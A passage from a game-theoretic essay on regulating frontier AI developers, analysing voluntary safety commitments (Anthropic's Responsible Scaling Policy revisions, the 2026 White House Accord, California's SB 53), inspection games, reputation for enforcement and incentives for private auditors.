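A regulator that punished all risk-taking would therefore do harm in the lowest range, and early in a technology's development the regulator may not know which range applies. Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to commit to safety, and punishing only those that break that commitment. The commitment takes effect only if both sides accept it. Developers that refuse are not punished, but the others then have no duty to work safely alongside them. In the simulations, this arrangement gave good results in all three ranges.

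Punishment needs someone who can detect a breach and slow the offender down. The enforcer may be an outside institution or a rival, but a rival must slow itself down too in order to punish. The risk of antitrust suits gives frontier AI developers another reason to hesitate. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A joint effort to hold back one competitor would surely attract more. The model counts only the developers' own losses from a disaster. If it included harm to everyone else, risk-taking would be worthwhile in fewer cases and the argument against punishing it would be weaker.

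### What happened when industries made promises

The best-known test of promises without penalties comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and pollution codes that its members had to adopt. For years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

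King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to 1,500 or so chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They measured toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, tended to be dirtier than their peers. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly.

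Members and non-members differed from the start, and statistical adjustments can correct only for measured differences. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that a shared code alone would change members' behaviour. It also shows that joining can be evidence that a firm is dirty. Dirty firms have more need of a better reputation, so they may be more likely to join. If half of all firms are clean, and 60% of clean firms and 80% of dirty ones join, then learning that a firm has joined lowers the probability that it is clean from 0.5 to 0.43.

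King and Lenox could do this study only because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as safety testing, information sharing and the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

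The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Scores were lowest for security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies published as well as what they did. Wang and colleagues used no press reports, leaks or outside analyses, so a company that protected its model weights but didn't describe how would have scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a careful company has good reason to keep quiet about security. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own, so they had fewer weights to protect.

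Suppose a regulator gives a developer a 0.5 probability of being careful rather than reckless. Suppose also that 90% of careful developers and 70% of reckless ones protect their weights properly, and that half of the developers in each group who do so publish the details. Finding no published details should lower the probability that the developer is careful to only 0.46, while an inspection that found no proper protection would lower it to 0.25. A zero on the scorecard is therefore far from proving that a developer broke its promise.

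A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because the study can't show what companies would have done without them. A large company that already tested its models and ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, would have scored well by carrying on as before. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, suit each company's role, and require a public report, for instance after six months, on what changed.

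### Breaking, reinterpreting and revising a promise

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can break it, reinterpret it or openly revise it. Each should affect a regulator's belief differently. Suppose a promise has become expensive, and the two types of developer respond as follows:

| What the developer does | Careful developers | Reckless developers | Belief that the developer is careful |
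|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Openly revises it before breaking it | 30% | 40% | 0.43 |
| Claims that the words meant something weaker | 8% | 25% | 0.24 |
| Breaks it and says nothing | 2% | 15% | 0.12 |

These percentages are assumptions, but their order seems reasonable. A company that openly revises a promise gives critics time to object, while one that quietly breaks it relies on nobody finding out.

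Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, provides examples of all three. In its public record of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late in the policy's first year. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. A careful company could easily be three days late, so the delay is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic also admits that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which matters more because the results may have understated what its models could do.

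Reinterpretation is harder for outsiders to detect. Anthropic also replaced the tasks its policy listed for testing a model's autonomy, and later acknowledged that one reading of the policy required it to update the text as well. It argued that the new tests were better, and they may well be. But ambiguity benefits reckless developers most. If a reckless developer could satisfy the wording of the one-month promise with superficial checks costing 0.5, it would do so for a chance of being left alone as low as one in twelve. A careful developer that spent 1 on real tests would need a chance of one in six, so the reckless developer would have the stronger incentive to appear to comply.

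Timing can make an open revision look more like a breach. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic published the change and called it minor, but eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. A company that lowers a requirement shortly before it takes effect probably knows whether it will benefit, which it couldn't know years in advance.

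The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions had paired capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

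Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

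Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced Risk Reports every three to six months and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list goals on which the company will publicly grade itself. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". The company retained some promises that apply only if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

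Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He also concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was making commitments it couldn't later abandon.

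In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credits the company for announcing the change in advance but doesn't think this excuses the change. He reports that some outside observers have concluded that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless.

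Anthropic's argument makes sense in the running example. In the equilibrium above, a careful developer has an even chance of gaining 6, so it keeps its promise only while doing so costs less than 3. If competition raised that cost to 4, careful developers would abandon the promise too, so abandoning it would be much weaker evidence of recklessness. In the table, if 70% of careful developers and 75% of reckless ones would revise a promise under such pressure, an open revision would lower the regulator's belief that the developer is careful only from 0.5 to 0.48.

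But competition was foreseeable in 2023. A company that expected to pause only if its rivals did could have said so prominently at the start, although the promise would then have earned it less goodwill. How strongly this counts against Anthropic therefore depends on how clearly the early versions warned readers, and on whether the company corrected people who took the pledge as unconditional. The revision also deprives the regulator of a later test, because Anthropic can now continue training if its safeguards fall behind without breaking its word.

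Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy no longer required this, and since April had said only that Anthropic remained free to pause if it saw fit.

A voluntary pause may be better evidence of care than one that fulfils a promise, because a reckless company with no promise to keep has less reason to pause. However, the November pause concerned general release rather than training, which the old pledge covered, and a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally. The company may also have withheld release for the other reasons discussed earlier, such as liability and publicity.

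A regulator that wants to rely on the policy also has to track its revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic publishes old versions and marks the changes in most revisions, which makes it harder to reinterpret the policy quietly. Some changes also reduce Anthropic's own control. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

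### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

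The Accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It should have an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

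Trump called the agreement "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and leaves open what auditors must test. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the agreement also does not require companies to publish their audit results.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticises the Accord's wording. CFIUS agreements must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, whereas the Accord says that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls, and a company can't breach a statement of belief. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the text quoted in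 The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the companies set no deadline in September, so nobody could have said when they were late.

That changed on 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss the Accord. CNA (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced afterwards. Outsiders could verify some of these undertakings much more easily than others:

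| Undertaking | Date | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement appeared, and how specific it was |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether an auditor exists, if the company or the auditor names it |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Very little beyond the company's word, unless it names the team's leaders and describes their powers |
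| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether the standards exist and what they require, but only if the company publishes them |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the company says the committee met, but not what it found |

The last undertaking is also the weakest, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by that date.

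Having an auditor is only weak evidence that a company is audited well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply, one with a rigorous audit and the other with a superficial one. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is real. A company could hire the consultants who designed its controls to audit them. A company that helps write the minimum standards can likewise make sure that it already meets them.

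Meeting the first deadlines will therefore be weak evidence of care. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 90% of reckless ones would hire an auditor by the end of December. A regulator that initially put the probability that a company is careful at 0.5 should raise it to only 0.51 if the company met the deadline, and lower it to 0.33 if the company missed it. The regulator could learn more by asking each company for its contract with the auditor, which would show what the auditor may examine, whom it may tell and whether the company can end the work early.

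The Accord also fits the theory of pre-emption. Its text says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time, and Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas. Companies that wanted to make the bill look unnecessary would have signed, as would those that sincerely wanted audits. The two groups may behave differently later if the bill fails and the audits continue to cost money.

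### When a promise acquires legal force

A law can make a company's own promise enforceable without deciding what the company must promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law lists topics that the framework must cover but mostly leaves the developer to decide how strict to be. A developer may also revise its framework, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

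A penalty changes what the regulator can learn from a kept promise. Suppose the law required every developer to make the one-month promise and set a fine for breaking it. If the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) were above 3, even reckless developers would wait, and the regulator would learn as little from a kept promise as from any other delay the law requires.

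With a smaller penalty of 1.5, a one-in-four chance of being left alone would be enough for a reckless developer to keep its promise. The regulator would respond by leaving developers alone less often. In the new equilibrium, two thirds of reckless developers would keep their promises, as before, but careful developers' payoff would fall from 2 to 0.5.

SB 53 differs from both cases because developers choose the content of their frameworks. A reckless developer that expects to break a promise can leave it out and avoid the penalty. In the running example, the one third of reckless developers that would have broken the one-month promise never make it. The other two thirds make and keep it, as do careful developers. The regulator learns as much as it did without a penalty, but it can learn this from the published framework without waiting for a breach. Under such a law, regulators should pay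 more attention to what a developer promises and which promises it later removes.

The fine alone would rarely make a company give up a month of sales. For a company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is about 2.4% of a month's revenue, and the share is far smaller for the largest developers. Several violations would cost more, and a court's finding that a company had broken its safety promises might frighten customers and investors.

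SB 53 doesn't cover every safety promise a company makes. Anthropic says in a footnote to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Breaching that policy would therefore not automatically breach the framework that California can enforce. A regulator has to check which document contains a promise before drawing conclusions from the company's willingness to keep it.

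Laws against deceptive practices can apply even to claims in a voluntary policy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose claims mislead consumers about something that matters to them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The firm expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives, which could uncover breaches that outsiders would never see.

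Deception law mainly punishes companies for misdescribing what they do, so a company that openly drops a promise runs less risk than one that breaks it while claiming to keep it. SB 53 similarly forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Such rules make a company's claim to have kept its promise more informative. Suppose the regulator can't observe whether a developer carried out a month of testing. Without the rules, reckless developers would skip the tests and say they had done them, so the regulator would learn nothing from the claim. If fear of prosecution stopped half of them from lying, the claim would be twice as likely from a careful developer as from a reckless one, and the regulator's probability that the developer is careful would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. However, lawyers will also advise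 every company to write "aim" and "believe" instead of "will". Because careful companies will get this advice too, vague wording is only weak evidence of recklessness.

A company can also make a promise directly to an enforcement authority. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who had been reviewing its plan to convert its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorney general agreed not to oppose the plan, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions on how it would be run. Its non-profit parent kept control, and a safety committee of the non-profit kept the power to halt a model's release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

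OpenAI's signature reveals little about its intentions, because the restructuring was so valuable to it. If the restructuring was worth 20, and the conditions would reduce that value by 2 for a careful developer and by 7 for a reckless one, both would have signed. Compliance also reveals little about the executives if they comply because the state could take them to court. The committee's decisions could be more revealing, provided the attorney general knows what the executives wanted. If the committee stops a release the executives proposed, the safeguard has worked, but the executives look less careful than before. If the committee never stops a release, the executives may be proposing only safe ones, or the committee may be unwilling to overrule them.

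## When a regulator's threat is credible

A penalty written into law affects a developer only if the developer expects the regulator to impose it. A threat is credible if whoever made it would find it worth carrying out when the time came. Game theorists test for this by backward induction, working out what would happen at the last step and then reasoning back to the start.

Suppose a regulator threatens to sue any developer that breaks its own safety framework. Suing would lower the regulator's payoff by 3 in staff time and political trouble, and winning would raise it by 2.

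1. After a breach, suing would leave the regulator 1 worse off than doing nothing, so it wouldn't sue.
2. The developer foresees this and ignores the threat.
3. It therefore breaks its framework whenever that is profitable.

If winning were worth 4, the regulator would sue, so the developer would comply and the lawsuit would never happen.

The main threat in the running example, oversight, is credible only in some cases. Oversight costs 4 and prevents harm of 10 if the developer is reckless, so a regulator that has identified a reckless developer will want to oversee it. But suppose the regulator threatens to oversee any developer that files a report late. If, after a late report, it still puts the probability that the developer is careful above 0.6, it would rather not oversee it, and the developer can work this out. Drastic threats often have the same weakness. Ordering a company to withdraw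 a model that thousands of businesses rely on would hurt those businesses too, so a developer may doubt that threat more than the threat of a fine.

Developers rarely know how much a lawsuit would cost the regulator or how much the regulator wants to win. This reverses the roles in the signalling game, because the regulator knows its own type and the developer has to infer it. A tough regulator punishes every breach it can prove, while a weak one would rather not punish any. Announcing strict enforcement doesn't reveal the regulator's type, since either type can make the announcement and both would like developers to believe it.

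### The inspection game

A regulator has to find a breach before it can punish it. Suppose a breach gains the developer 6 but brings a penalty of 20 if the regulator inspects, for a net payoff of −14. An inspection costs the regulator 1, always catches a breach, and prevents the harm of 5 that an uncaught breach would do.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | regulator −1, developer 0 | regulator 0, developer 0 |
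| Developer breaches | regulator −1, developer −14 | regulator −5, developer 6 |

No pair of predictable choices is stable here. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money. If it never inspected, the developer would always breach, and the regulator would want to start inspecting. In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable:

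1. The developer is indifferent between complying and breaching when the expected penalty equals the gain. That requires an inspection rate of 6/20, or 30%.
2. The regulator is indifferent between inspecting and staying at home when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of looking. That requires a breach rate of 1/5, or 20%.

If the penalty doubles to 40, the regulator needs to inspect only 15% of the time to keep the developer indifferent. The breach rate stays at 20% because it depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits. With fewer inspections, the chance of an uncaught breach rises from 14% to 17%. The regulator's average loss is still 1, because the extra harm equals the savings on inspections. A bigger gain from breaching doesn't change the breach rate either. If a breach gained the developer 12 and the penalty were back at 20, the regulator would inspect 60% of the time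 and the developer would still breach 20% of the time.

*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this a paradox that undermines the case for deterrence, and re-examines it with models in which a limited number of players learn over time. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same logic in a setting where one AI model answers questions and a second decides whether to audit the answers. Harsher penalties discourage bad answers but weaken the second model's incentive to audit. With the numbers above, their formula gives the same 30% and 20%.

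Their model also includes a cost for false alarms, which in regulation could be complaints about harassment. If these complaints cost the regulator another 1 each time it inspected a compliant developer, the breach rate would rise from 20% to 33%, because the regulator would inspect only when it was more likely to find a breach. Without that added cost, halving the cost of an inspection to 0.5 would cut the breach rate from 20% to 10%, which doubling the fine could not do. If embedded evaluators make breaches cheaper to find, they may deter more of them than a larger fine would.

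Real players may not settle at these percentages. Agarwal and colleagues point out that players who adjust their behaviour gradually don't generally converge to the equilibrium. They therefore changed the rewards as training went on, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming tests. A regulator and a developer that learned by trial and error might alternate between lax periods and crackdowns instead of settling.

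The paradox also assumes that the penalty matters only to the developer. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, which applies the inspection game to tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. A tax authority collects the fines it imposes. An AI regulator may not keep the money, but a large fine could still bring it publicity and a bigger budget. If doubling the penalty also raised the value to the regulator of catching a breach from 5 to 8, the breach rate would fall from 20% to 12.5%.

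### Committing to inspect

A regulator that can commit to an inspection rate avoids the paradox. If it commits to inspecting just over 30% of the time and developers believe it, they no longer gain from a breach. The regulator then spends about 0.3 on inspections and suffers no breaches, whereas without commitment it loses 1 on average. Penalties also matter again, because doubling the penalty halves both the inspection rate the regulator has to promise and its costs.

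*Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) calls this "inspector leadership" and traces it to Maschler (1966). The inspector uses the same random schedule as before, but the other side now obeys the law as long as inspections remain. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes leadership as a natural fit for such games.

The commitment is hard to keep. Once every developer complies, each inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so a regulator under pressure to save money will be tempted to skip the next one. Developers should expect this, by backward induction. A regulator can make the commitment more believable by giving up some control over it. For example, a statute could set the number of inspections, a public lottery could pick the dates, or the regulator could sign a multi-year contract with an outside evaluator.

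A fixed number of inspections creates its own problem, because developers can tell when the inspections have run out. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. Suppose a regulator can make one inspection a year and the developer could breach in any quarter. With the payoffs above, the regulator should inspect in each of the first three quarters with a probability of about 16% and save the inspection for the last quarter with a probability of 53%. But if it inspects before the last quarter, the developer knows there will be no more inspections that year. Under leadership, the developer complies only until the inspection happens. A regulator that could occasionally make a second inspection would avoid giving developers that certainty.

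### A reputation for toughness

In 1978 Selten showed by backward induction that a weak regulator, one that loses by punishing, can't frighten developers by punishing a few early breaches if everybody knows that it is weak and how many breaches it could still face. It won't punish the last breach, because there is nobody left to frighten. Punishing the second-to-last breach therefore can't affect the last, so the regulator won't punish the second-to-last either, and so on back to the first. This is a paradox because, intuitively, a few early punishments should frighten everyone else. Selten called it the chain-store paradox, after a shop chain threatening to start price wars with new competitors.

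Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found that a little doubt about the chain store's type (here, the regulator's) is enough to change the result. Suppose a regulator faces a series of developers, and each decides once whether to breach. A developer gains 6 from a breach and loses 20 from punishment, and everybody knows both figures. A tough regulator always punishes. A weak one loses 3 each time it punishes but gains 5 from every breach it deters.

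1. With one episode left, a weak regulator has no reputation to protect and doesn't punish. The developer complies only if its belief that the regulator is tough exceeds 6/20, or 0.3.
2. With two episodes left and a belief below 0.3, a weak regulator sometimes punishes in order to look tough. It can't always do so, because punishment would then reveal nothing and the last developer would breach anyway. It punishes just often enough to raise the last developer's belief to exactly 0.3.
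3. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of punishment is then the current belief divided by 0.3. The developer complies if that chance exceeds 0.3, which means that the belief has to exceed 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.
4. Each further episode multiplies the threshold by 0.3 again, so with *n* episodes left it is 0.3 to the power *n*.

| Episodes left | Belief in a tough regulator needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|
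| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% |

If developers think there is a 5% chance that the regulator is tough, they comply as long as at least three episodes remain. In a series of ten, the first eight developers comply. Since none of them tests the regulator, nobody learns whether it is tough, and developers still put the chance at 5% after the eighth episode. A regulator can therefore have full compliance and still almost certainly be weak.

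The ninth developer breaches because the chance of punishment has fallen to one in six. If the regulator doesn't respond, the tenth developer knows the regulator is weak and breaches as well. If the regulator punishes the ninth, the tenth developer's belief that the regulator is strong rises to 0.3, and the tenth may either breach or comply.

The model makes the strong assumptions that developers observe every breach and every response, know how many episodes remain, and think the regulator might punish a breach even when doing so hurts the regulator. It also assumes that each developer cares only about its own episode, which doesn't describe frontier AI well. A company that expects to release ten more models has more reason to find out whether the regulator is weak than one that will release a single model. Kreps and Wilson also considered two long-lived opponents, each unsure of the other's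 type, and found that the contest was closer to a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other.

The series may end sooner than it seems, because a new government or a new agency head can mean a new type of regulator. The current regulator may have only two or three major releases left in which its reputation matters. On this theory, developers should become bolder before an election they expect to change the regulator. A permanent agency whose leaders serve long, overlapping terms would have less of this problem.

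The thresholds also depend on how large the penalty is compared with the gain. If a breach gained a developer 18 instead of 6, each episode would lower the threshold by only 10%. A 5% belief that the regulator is tough would then deter a breach only if at least 29 episodes were left. If the gain were larger than the penalty, even a regulator known to be tough would deter nobody.

### When the law caps the penalty

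Current law sometimes puts regulators in that last position. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. The EU caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

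For a company with turnover above €500 million, 3% is the higher figure, and it amounts to about eleven days of sales. To compare this with the gain from a breach, suppose a developer skips a required month of testing, and that having the new model a month earlier raises that month's revenue by 10%. Treating dollars and euros as equal:

| | Company with annual revenue of 500 million | Company with annual revenue of 20 billion |
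|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a month early | 4.2 million | 167 million |
| Maximum under SB 53 for one violation | 1 million | 1 million |
| Maximum in the EU | 15 million | 600 million |
| Chance of the EU maximum needed to deter | 28% | 28% |

Under SB 53, neither company would lose money by breaching, even if it were certain to pay the fine, unless the state could show many separate violations. The EU's fine could deter both, but only if they thought they had at least a 28% chance of paying the maximum, and regulators seldom start with the maximum. The result also depends on the length of the head start. If the developer gained four months instead of one, its extra revenue would be 40% of a month's sales, which is more than the EU's maximum fine of 36%.

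The EU can threaten more than fines. According to Stan, the Commission can also evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market, and fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Losing European customers could cost a large developer far more than 3% of turnover. But restricting access would also harm those customers, so for the reason given at the start, this threat is less credible than a fine, at least once many businesses depend on the model. Blocking a model before release would be easier because nobody yet depends on it.

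Small penalties can deter more if the regulator concentrates on past offenders. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, tried to explain why most American polluters seemed to comply with environmental rules most of the time even though regulators rarely fined them. He proposed that regulators watched known violators more closely, and that firms would comply for a while to escape this attention.

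Suppose the law caps the fine at 5. A breach worth 6 is profitable even if the regulator catches it every time, so a regulator that treated all developers alike would deter none of them. In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts developers into two groups. It inspects the ordinary group half the time, and if it finds a breach, it moves the developer to the watched group without a fine. It inspects the watched group every time and fines every breach. A developer that complies there has a one-in-four chance each period of returning to the ordinary group.

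A watched developer could go on breaching and make 1 each period after the fine. But if it complies until it gets out, and breaches only in the ordinary group, it spends a third of its time there and makes 2 a period on average. So it complies two thirds of the time, although no fine is ever as large as the gain from a breach. (This holds only for a developer that cares enough about the future.)

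Two thirds may be a good result for ordinary pollution, where the damage builds up gradually, but it is much less reassuring for a dangerous AI model, where a single breach might be enough to cause serious harm. However, being watched probably costs an AI developer more than this example assumes. Suppose the extra inspections and delays cost a developer 4 a period even when it complies. With a one-in-four chance of leaving the watched group each period, it would expect to stay for four periods and lose 16 in total. A breach in the ordinary group would put the developer in the watched group half the time, for an average cost of 8, so a gain of 6 would no longer be worth it. When fines are capped at a low level, the power to slow an offender's next few releases may therefore be more useful than the fine itself.

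### Paying inspectors, and revealing how good they are

Governments may also leave much of the inspecting to private firms, whose incentives then matter as well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator. A regulator can invest in good tools and staff at a cost of 1 unit and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or invest nothing and catch none. AI companies can see which kind of regulator they have, and some behave safely only when it is capable. The government pays the regulators but can't tell which ones are capable.

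Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails for much the same reason as in the inspection game. A capable regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it invested. A regulator that invests nothing breaks even. In the long run, regulators stop investing and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators, except when the government discovers that they missed a breach they should have caught. If the payment is 1.2, a capable regulator whose companies behave safely keeps 0.2 after its investment. An incapable one attracts unsafe companies, misses their breaches and loses its payment. In the simulations, many but not all regulators then invest. The scheme depends on the government finding missed breaches independently, so the government still needs its own inspectors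 or incident reports.

The peer-reviewed version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), adds that the benefit is weaker with about 10 AI companies instead of the 50 in the main model. There are fewer than that at the frontier, so the scheme might help less where it matters most. It also differs from what American states are trying. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five of these bodies, whose certificates would help companies in court. A certifier paid by the developers it certifies may lose customers if it is strict, whereas the bounty scheme would at least pay it for catching an unsafe company.

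A capable regulator is probably right to advertise its abilities, but doing so can be bad for regulators as a group. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an attacker and a defender, where the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that doesn't know which it faces makes a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2 whether it is strong or weak. Now suppose the defender has an AI adviser that can prove in public that it is strong. A strong defender's adviser does so, the attacker leaves that defender alone, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker can now infer that a defender without such proof is weak, so it launches a major attack that leaves that defender at −10. On average the defender gets −3.5, compared with 2 when nobody could prove anything.

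This is the unravelling described earlier for test results, except that here it hurts the side with the secret. The example isn't about regulation, but the same thing can happen to regulators. The developer in the earlier example gains 6 from a breach and loses 20 if caught, so it complies if the chance of being caught is above 30%. Suppose capable regulators catch 60% of breaches and the others catch none.

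- If 60% of regulators are capable and developers can't tell which, the chance of being caught is 36% and every developer complies. If the capable regulators then proved their ability, developers under the other 40% would start to breach.
- If only 40% are capable, the chance is 24% and every developer breaches. Proof of ability would then help, because developers under the capable regulators would start to comply.

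Publishing a regulator's technical abilities is therefore a good idea when developers think little of regulators in general, but not when weak regulators are benefiting from the reputation of strong ones. In that case, regulators would do better to agree on secrecy before any of them knows how capable it will be. Mattsson and colleagues make the same point about their defender, which would avoid the loss if its adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing. Without a binding rule, each strong regulator would be tempted to reveal its abilities.

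### Threats of new law in Britain and the United States

Voluntary schemes depend on the threat that the government will legislate if companies misbehave. This threat works only if a company's own conduct changes the chance of a law. If a law is 80% likely whatever companies do, the threat gives them no reason to keep a voluntary promise.

The British government's threat has had roughly this weakness. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it said it would seek legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It didn't offer to drop the plan if developers behaved well, or threaten to legislate sooner if they behaved badly. By the autumn of 2026 no such law had passed, and the government's AI testing institute still depended on companies agreeing to give it access. When Anthropic decided in September not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the government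 had announced no consequence for withholding a model.

The delay has probably made the plan less believable. Suppose developers initially saw a 50% chance that the government was serious, and that a serious government had a 50% chance of passing a law each year. After two years without a law, they should lower their estimate that the government is serious to 20%. There may be good reasons for the delay, such as a crowded parliamentary timetable or a wish to see what other countries do, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate cares mainly about whether the law is coming.

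The US federal government has made a weaker statement. The White House Accord mentions possible future legislation but doesn't specify when it would come or what would prompt it. President Trump, who would have to sign any such law unless Congress overrode his veto, was dismissing safety warnings in the same month. Developers could reasonably conclude that carrying out the threat would be politically difficult for this administration, because it would have to abandon its own position. But Congress can act separately and is already considering a bill, and a serious accident could change the President's mind.

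The American threat would be easier to strengthen in one respect, because the dates that the White House announced in December give it specific events to respond to, such as a company failing to hire an auditor by the end of the month. The administration could announce that it will support the FRONTIER Act if any signatory misses a deadline. Each company would then know what its own failure might cause. Backward induction would still apply, since the administration would have to want the bill when the deadline passed. It could make the threat more credible by agreeing the bill's text with Congress beforehand, which would leave less work to do after a breach.

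## What non-enforcement reveals

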